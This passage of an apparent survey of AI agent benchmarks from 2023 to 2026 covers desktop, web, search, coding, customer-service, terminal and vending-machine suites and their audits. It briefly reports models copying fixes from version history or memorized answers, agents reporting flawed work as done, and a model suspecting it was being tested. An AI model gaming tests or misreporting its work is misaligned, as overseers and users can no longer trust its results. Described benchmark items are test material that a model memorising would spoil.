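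Such training continues, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers computer-use environments in its review of training data. But developers' launch documents seldom separate the effects of vision, training and general ability, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the rise from 22% to 86%.

### Longer desktop tasks

Success on two-minute tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do an afternoon's work. XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presented 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts in the mailbox to charges in a bank account, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the claim. One piece of evidence doesn't fit, and the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another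 model, before submitting.

The suite gives partial credit through an average of 27 checkpoints per task and also counts the tasks an agent fully completed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 54.8% in partial credit, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at a cost of about $72 per task. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% in partial credit and fully completed 13.0% of the tasks.

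Task length explains only part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Even the shorter tasks were much harder for them than the tasks in the first OSWorld. The agents could operate the programs well enough, but they forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted without checking. Each model examined spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

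Grading the intermediate steps also lowers scores on short tasks, though by less. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used model judges, tested against human annotations, to decide which subgoals an agent had met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

OSWorld 2.0 scores rose quickly after June, but the test now has several versions. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 77.9%. Steel.dev cautions that this run used modified tasks and grading. OpenAI used a subset that works without internet access. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on that subset, taking about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. Google DeepMind lists results on the offline subset of a later release, OSWorld-2.1, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon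 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 80.9%.

OpenAI's scores include partial credit, and Google's almost certainly do too, so they can make agents seem to finish more tasks than they do. Simular's agent Sai scored 73.0% with partial credit, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, but completed only 28.25% of the tasks. The completion rate matters more to a user who needs a whole task done, such as filing an expense claim. Simular helped create the benchmark and reported Sai's result itself.

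### Live websites and "An Illusion of Progress?"

WebVoyager (January 2024) tests agents on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. A model uses screenshots from each run to judge whether the agent completed the task. The agent released with the benchmark scored 59%. A year later, Operator scored 87%, and the developers of Browser Use, an open-source scaffold, reported 89%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked this with a broader test, Online-Mind2Web. It has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and people graded the agents' runs. Browser Use fell to 30%. Operator did best with 61%, followed by Anthropic's agent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 56%. The other recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, which scored 31%.

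WebVoyager's tasks were part of the problem. Many were so simple that an agent that could do little more than run a Google search and open a result solved 51% of the benchmark. The tasks also covered only 15 sites, so developers could tune an agent to the test. Online-Mind2Web has more tasks with many steps, and Operator completed 83% of the tasks that take up to five steps but 43% of those that take eleven or more.

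Xue and colleagues found that the automatic judges then in use often disagreed with people about whether a run had succeeded. They built a better judge, which agreed with people about 85% of the time. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but the roughly 15% disagreement is larger than many of the differences between agents' success rates.

Later results on Online-Mind2Web depend heavily on the scaffold and its cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the best of 22 combinations of model and scaffold was GPT-5 with the old SeeAct scaffold, at 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser Use, where the full set of tasks cost $1,577, and 36.7% in SeeAct, where it cost $246. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 92.8% for GPT-5.4 using only screenshots. The Online-Mind2Web paper's assessment was sound for the agents of early 2025, but it no longer describes the best agents.

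### Do simulated sites predict live ones?

Operator's results suggest that scores on simulated websites can predict scores on live ones. It scored 58% on WebArena, which is simulated, and 61% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Its 87% on WebVoyager was much further from its Online-Mind2Web score, although WebVoyager also uses live sites. GPT-5.4's results suggest the opposite, since it scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. The difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the grader seem to matter at least as much as whether the site is real. A proper test would give an agent the same task on a site and on its copy, with the same grader, but none of these suites does that.

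Live tests also leave out some of the difficulties of the live web. For example, *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) skipped any task whose website was inaccessible at the time. This is reasonable for comparing models, but in everyday use an agent that can't get into a site leaves the user's task unfinished.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that the older suites inflated scores because their environments were mostly static and came with clean text descriptions, unlike the messy interfaces of real software. The company also argues that agents mostly avoid using the interface and that larger models won't fix this. *OSWorld 2.0* found some avoidance, with GPT-5.5 spending 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct requests to programs rather than on clicking.

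The office test that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim about larger models. Its 52 tasks use the real web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and agents get only screenshots, with no text from the page. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Five of the models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to faulty clicks, typing or saving. Most of the few points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line.

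Avoiding the interface still makes sense when possible. The top models scored two to three points higher with code tools than with the browser, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90.

The remaining errors are mostly misreadings, such as taking a wrong value from the screen, and agents rarely notice them. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The test is also fairly easy, since each task starts with a clear brief and the right files. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 has neither, and the best agents still fail more often than they succeed there.

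### Searching for facts that are hard to find

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests persistence in searching rather than skill with an interface. It has 1,266 questions, each written by working backwards from an obscure fact. One asks for a paper from a certain conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone can check a proposed answer in a few minutes, but finding it by brute force means going through thousands of papers and looking up where their authors studied.

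OpenAI's testers, working without AI help, gave up on 71% of the BrowseComp questions after two hours, and about one in seven of the answers they did find was wrong. GPT-4o with a browser scored 1.9%. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for this kind of search, scored 51.5%, which put it ahead of the human baseline from the start. By late 2025 the highest score in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* was 68.9%, for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.

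Scores passed 80% in early 2026, with GPT-5.4 at 82.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those three scores differ by at most 14 questions, too few to rank the models with any confidence.

Letting several agents search at once makes a bigger difference. According to R&D World, it raised Claude Mythos 5's score on BrowseComp from 88.0% to 93.3% and Opus 4.8's from 84.3% to 88.5%. The method suits BrowseComp well because agents can divide up the candidate answers, and an answer is easy to check once found. Filing an expense claim is much harder to divide up because each step depends on the ones before it.

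## Agents repairing real software, 2023–2026

Software repairs are also easy to check, because most large projects come with automatic tests. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, uses such tests to grade models on bugs that human developers have already fixed. The best model at the time solved 2% of its tasks. By July 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner and easier subset, had reached 96%. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the subset in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and leaked answers.

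### How a fixed bug becomes a task

Projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code, keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. A developer who resolves one submits the changed code as a pull request, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

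The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code from just before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove, without seeing the original fix or the tests. The repaired code must pass both the tests that failed because of the bug (fail-to-pass tests) and those that already passed (pass-to-pass tests). The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average original fix changes 33 of them.

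One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue includes the code that triggers the crash and an error message showing that the variable kern has no value yet. An agent can run this code to reproduce the crash, find kernS among SymPy's files, and change it so that kern always has a value when the failing line runs. The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). Any change that achieves this is accepted, as long as the pass-to-pass tests still pass.

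A repair can fix the reported case and still be wrong. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, one section of the output ignored a formatting setting. A model that Jimenez and colleagues trained edited the correct function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a test that ran with the setting off.

### From 2% to 12% with a better scaffold

The best model in the first study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It was not working as an agent. A keyword search picked out some files, and Claude 2 had to write the whole patch in one attempt, without looking at other files or running anything. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when Claude 2 received exactly the right files, it solved only 4.8%, and it solved 5.9% when it saw just the lines that needed changing and 15 lines on either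 side. More than half of its patches in the main test were too malformed for the grader to apply.

Two agents did much better in spring 2024. In March the startup Cognition announced Devin, a commercial coding agent, and reported that it solved about 14% of a random quarter of the tasks. In May *SWE-agent* reported 12.47% on the full set with GPT-4 Turbo. Devin's sample was too small to show that it was the better agent. SWE-agent was open-source, and its developers at Princeton tested which of its parts affected performance.

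The SWE-agent paper argues that a command line designed for people is a poor fit for a model. Editing several lines with standard commands is awkward, and a bad edit may produce no error message. SWE-agent has a single command that replaces a range of lines and then shows the result, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would break the code. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and a search with more than 50 results returns only a request to be more specific. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each so that old material doesn't fill the model's context.

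The developers then removed or changed these parts one at a time and tested each version on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo throughout.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax checker | 15.0% |
| All old outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
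| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Plain command line, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Keyword search and a single answer | 2.7% |

One percentage point is three tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise. Letting the model act in a loop through a plain command line raised its score by about eight points, and the special interface added about another seven. The paper's figure of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent with a command-line agent that had no worked example. The agent did worse with a badly designed search tool than with none, because it paged through every match until it ran out of money or context.

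Editing mistakes also made further mistakes more likely. About half of the runs on the full set included at least one edit that the syntax checker rejected. An agent starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it right, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt.

In 2024, an agent's score depended more on its scaffold than on which of the two leading models it used. With SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% on SWE-bench Lite, five points below GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

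### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the remaining failures occurred because the tests required details that the agents had not been given. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The test requires the repaired function to print a specific warning that the setting is out of date. The project's developers had agreed on the wording in a discussion that the agent can't see, so a sensible repair would almost certainly fail the test.

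OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from one reviewer was enough to exclude a task, so the 68.3% that were excluded probably included some good ones. OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench selected 500 of the remaining tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

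GPT-4o, running in the Agentless scaffold, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Some of this increase came from an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need an hour or more for 22% of the original tasks, compared with 9% of the verified ones. But scores also rose among tasks with the same difficulty rating, as expected if many of the excluded tasks had been impossible. Nobody timed people doing the tasks, so these estimates are the closest thing SWE-bench has to a human baseline.

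Developers soon began to report scores on Verified with almost every new model, and the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* made a prediction about it.

| Model | Date | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% |
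| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.0% |

These figures all come from the developers themselves. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collected most of Anthropic's figures and noted several changes of method. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested without the custom scaffold used for earlier models, and the score for Opus 4.6 is an average over 25 trials with a modified prompt. VentureBeat reported the score for Sonnet 4.5, R&D World reported Fable 5's, and the technology site gmagazine reported Opus 5's.

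The path from 2% to 96% thus includes changes of model, scaffold and tasks. Comparisons that change only one of them give a better idea of what each contributed:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: single answer to SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | 2.7% | 18.0% |
| Tasks: full SWE-bench to Verified | GPT-4o, Agentless | 16% | 33.2% |
| Model: GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-agent, Lite | 18.0% | 62.7% |

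The last figure comes from LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Lite (SWE-agent)*, and SWE-agent may have changed somewhat in those two years. Even so, a 45-point gain is much larger than the other two, and Lite still contains many of the faulty tasks that OpenAI excluded from Verified. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly the same in two scaffolds, which suggests that newer models also depend less on the scaffold. Better models account for most of the rise after 2024.

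Such comparisons require a stable setup, which is hard to maintain over several years. Epoch AI runs its own tests on the 484 tasks that work on its computers. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so older scores are comparable with newer ones only for models that Epoch AI retested.

### Why OpenAI dropped the suite

Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

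In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One repair of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function named get_annotation. The tests import this function by name, so any repair that names it differently fails, even though the issue never mentions the function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the issue. One SymPy fix resolved three issues at once, and the task describes only one of them but tests for all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

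The 59.4% covers only the tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. If all 82 had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 84%, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, so it must have solved at least 57 of them. The reviewers may have been too strict in some cases, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a test requires from the project's conventions, or may have memorized the answer.

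OpenAI found direct evidence that GPT-5.2 used memorized information. The model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that isn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the fix for a bug that let usernames end in a line break. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 reconstructed a third fix from a fragment of the issue. OpenAI checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers in its questions.

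This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published no count of memorized tasks and no score without them. Memorization had seemed less of a problem in 2023, when Claude 2 did about equally well on issues that developers resolved before that year and on later ones. Anthropic, which kept reporting SWE-bench scores, screens its results for signs of memorization. In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, it stated that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without the suspect tasks. But the blogger ddxgz objects in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic didn't identify those tasks. On this evidence, the improvement from one model to the next is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

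### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. The benchmark leaves out the smallest repairs, and its average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. Each task comes with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect, which should prevent problems like the one with get_annotation.

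The suite has three parts, to limit contamination. The public part has 731 tasks from projects under copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, although it cannot stop them. Another 858 tasks from similar projects stay private, so that Scale can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from unpublished code that Scale bought from startups.

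The first scores on *SWE-Bench Pro* were low. Scale AI reported 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the public part, when most leading models scored above 70% on Verified. The scores depended heavily on the setup. Scale AI's leaderboard later listed GPT-5 at 36.3% with up to 250 turns per task, and Deng and colleagues report 41.8% with up to 50. All three GPT-5 results used the SWE-agent scaffold.

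OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first number is the lowest of the three figures for GPT-5, and the second is Anthropic's own result for Claude Mythos 5. Starting from the 41.8% figure instead would reduce the eight-month gain from 57 points to about 39.

By November 2026 the highest score reported by a developer was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. In Scale's standard scaffold the highest was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, followed by GPT-5.4 at 59.1%. The scaffold probably explains little of this gap, since OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4, which Quesma (2026) lists as 57.7%, is slightly lower than Scale's. A more likely explanation is that Scale has not tested the newest models.

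Scores on the startups' private code are the best evidence of how agents handle projects they can't have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results, at 17.8%. In June 2026, Wombatech, which reproduces Scale's leaderboards, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 23.4%, about half of its 45.9% on the public tasks. The gap could come from memorized public code or from harder private tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 47.1% on the same private code, so agents were improving quickly even without public answers to learn from.

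Pro also proved flawed, because its test computers held each project's version history, which could include the original fix. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis removed the suite from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from that history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, altered the official setup before testing to prevent such copying.

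Then OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and two groups examined these further. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions, but some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. Faults on Pro can therefore raise or lower a score, and an agent can exceed 70% without having memorized anything. OpenAI's earlier search for contamination had found fewer cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

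### The kind of work these tests cover

By 2026 the best agents could reliably make small, well-described repairs in popular Python projects. Their results on the startups' code suggest that they can also do this in unfamiliar projects, though less reliably. Of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, Deng and colleagues count 161 that need only one or two changed lines, and OpenAI's reviewers thought 196 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes.

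Agents score lower when tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 solved 96.0% of Verified but 59.4% of SWE-bench Multimodal, where issues include images. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on 20 much longer projects, using an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. The leading agents completed fewer than 30% of the projects.

Each SWE-bench task starts after someone has noticed a problem, written it up and decided that it deserves a fix. The agent can't ask the user what they meant, and it doesn't have to maintain its code afterwards. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that human developers often reorganized the surrounding code to prevent later bugs, whereas the models of 2023 changed as little as possible and did little to match the project's style. The tests don't measure this difference, so maintainers might still reject a patch that passes them all.

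## Harder task suites that replaced saturated ones, 2024–2026

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. From 2024 on, researchers and companies built harder suites for customer service, office work, machine-learning research, command-line work and running a small business. Agents scored above 50% on some within weeks. On others, such as a simulated year of running a vending machine, the best agents still score far below what a skilled person could probably achieve.

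### Why a suite wears out

A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it can't rise at a steady pace forever, even if agents improve at one. Plotted against ability, it follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near the floor, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A common formula for the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where p is the chance of success, a is the agent's ability and d is the difficulty of the task. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Wherever the agent starts, adding 1.1 to its ability triples its odds, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure.

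Suppose an agent scores 1% on a suite of equally hard tasks and then improves in eight equal steps, each of which triples its odds:

| Steps of improvement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

The fourth and fifth steps together add 50 points, while the first and last add about five. Someone who saw only the scores would think that progress sped up sharply and then stalled.

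Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, so scores rise more gradually with capability than they would if every task were equally hard. Faulty tasks also lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from early models to saturation. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

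### Customers who don't explain everything at once

SWE-bench gives an agent the full problem at the start, whereas a customer service agent has to learn it from the customer. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays the customer. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks how much each would save. The agent has to look up the order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and process only the return.

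A script then compares the shop's database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. It checks nothing else in the conversation, so it would not detect an agent that processed the return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the shop's rules require.

GPT-4o scored highest at launch, with 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the 50 airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points on the retail tasks, where common sense is mostly enough, but fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks.

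τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. If its 61.2% success rate on single attempts had applied equally to every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Measuring repeated attempts also keeps a suite useful for longer. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has little left to gain on single attempts, but its pass^8 is only 66%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still used τ-bench to study consistency, partly because its long conversations give errors time to accumulate.

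The successor, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025. Its main addition, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), was 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. For example, an agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on the customer's phone. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on these tasks, on which no previous model had scored above 49%.

The new telecom tasks were not harder for every model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, GPT-5 scored 30.0% on the old airline tasks, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 54.0%. GPT-5's airline and telecom results come from different scaffolds, so they don't prove that the telecom tasks are easier, but they do show that a suite's release date is a poor guide to its difficulty.

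### Office work and machine-learning research

Xu and colleagues' TheAgentCompany (December 2024) simulates a small software company with its own chat, file storage and project tracker. Its 175 tasks come from jobs such as programming, finance and human resources, and some require the agent to ask simulated colleagues for information. Agents earn partial credit at checkpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24% of the tasks at launch, and a 2025 revision of the paper lists 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

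MLE-bench tests agents on past machine-learning competitions. The agent receives a competition's description and data, trains a model and submits predictions. A script scores the predictions and checks whether they would have won a medal on the original leaderboard of human entrants. When the benchmark launched, o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of the competitions, with a single attempt at each.

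PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code itself and running the experiments. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed rubric that the paper's authors helped develop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours.

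### Four generations of Terminal-Bench

In May 2025 the Terminal-Bench team released 80 tasks for agents that work through a command line. The tasks include building the Linux kernel from source code and finding two peaks in a light spectrum. Each comes with an isolated computer, a human-verified solution, and tests. The spectrum data used a different unit from the usual one, and an early agent looked for the peaks in the wrong place, got a fit with negative peak heights, and accepted it after what it described as a sanity check.

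Thirty-seven days after the release, on June 25, the Terminal-Bench team announced that an agent from the company Warp had scored 52%. Version 2.0 followed in November. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that they wanted harder and better-checked tasks. One old task was to download a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot protections.

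Scores on the new version also rose quickly. The record scores in Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* rise from 64.9% in late 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026. In May the Terminal-Bench team published version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a score of 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra in September and now labels the suite archived.

By then the team had moved on to version 3.0, with 74 longer and more varied tasks. The Terminal-Bench team compared six models on both versions:

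| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0. The S-curve explains only a small part of this increase. On version 2.1, Fable 5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.8, and the same ratio would give it a lead of about six points on version 3.0. Noise may account for some of the rest, but the new tasks probably also require skills that the old ones hardly tested.

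Terminal-Bench 4.0 came out within months. The team gave every task an eight-hour limit, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, which the team defines as every latest-generation model solving the task in five out of five attempts. In September OpenAI reported a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score on version 3.0 was 34.4%, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Fable 5, with no change to the model, scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, a gain of about 11 points due to the repairs and longer limits.

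Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister suite of 70 tasks from researchers' own work in fields from biology to engineering, is saturating even faster. When it came out in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 30.0%. In September, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's table repeats the suite's original scores for Opus 5 and two other models, so OpenAI is at least treating its result as comparable to them.

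### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep doing a simple job for a long time. Models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Others went off on tangents and rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to be the cause.

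Andon Labs has since replaced Vending-Bench with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over several runs. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, $15,515.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. This estimates what is possible, not what people averaged when they tried it, so the gap to an ordinary shopkeeper could be much smaller.

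Vending-Bench scores agents by bank balance, which has no fixed maximum, so the suite can't saturate in the usual way. The measure is noisy, though, and newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11,182 for the older Opus 5, whose average has a margin of about $2,100. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it suspected a test all year and even recalled details of the original paper. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore reflect caution more than a lack of business sense.

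In late November Andon Labs moved on to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but it made no sales, and an agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher. The results show a floor effect, and 77 hours is very little time to build a business.

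### Rebuilding whole programs

Software suites mostly test agents on changing existing code. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests them on rebuilding an entire program. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but can't see the source code or use the internet. To solve the task, its version must exactly match the original's output on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of these tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing the answers.

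One of the 25 target programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one, about an obscure command for editing dates, so gotree remains unsolved under the suite's rule.

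*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presents preliminary results, which METR and Epoch AI published in April 2026, as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The results support this for tasks in which an agent rebuilds an existing program. The original program gives the agent a perfect specification and an answer to any question about what the new one should do, which few software projects can offer. The models had also probably seen much of the original code in training, but they rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others that they seemed to remember.

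The full suite came out in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best launch score, 56%, and that no model could solve the most complex programs, so the remaining 44 points are concentrated among the harder programs. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with the launch score.

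### Do suites wear out faster now?

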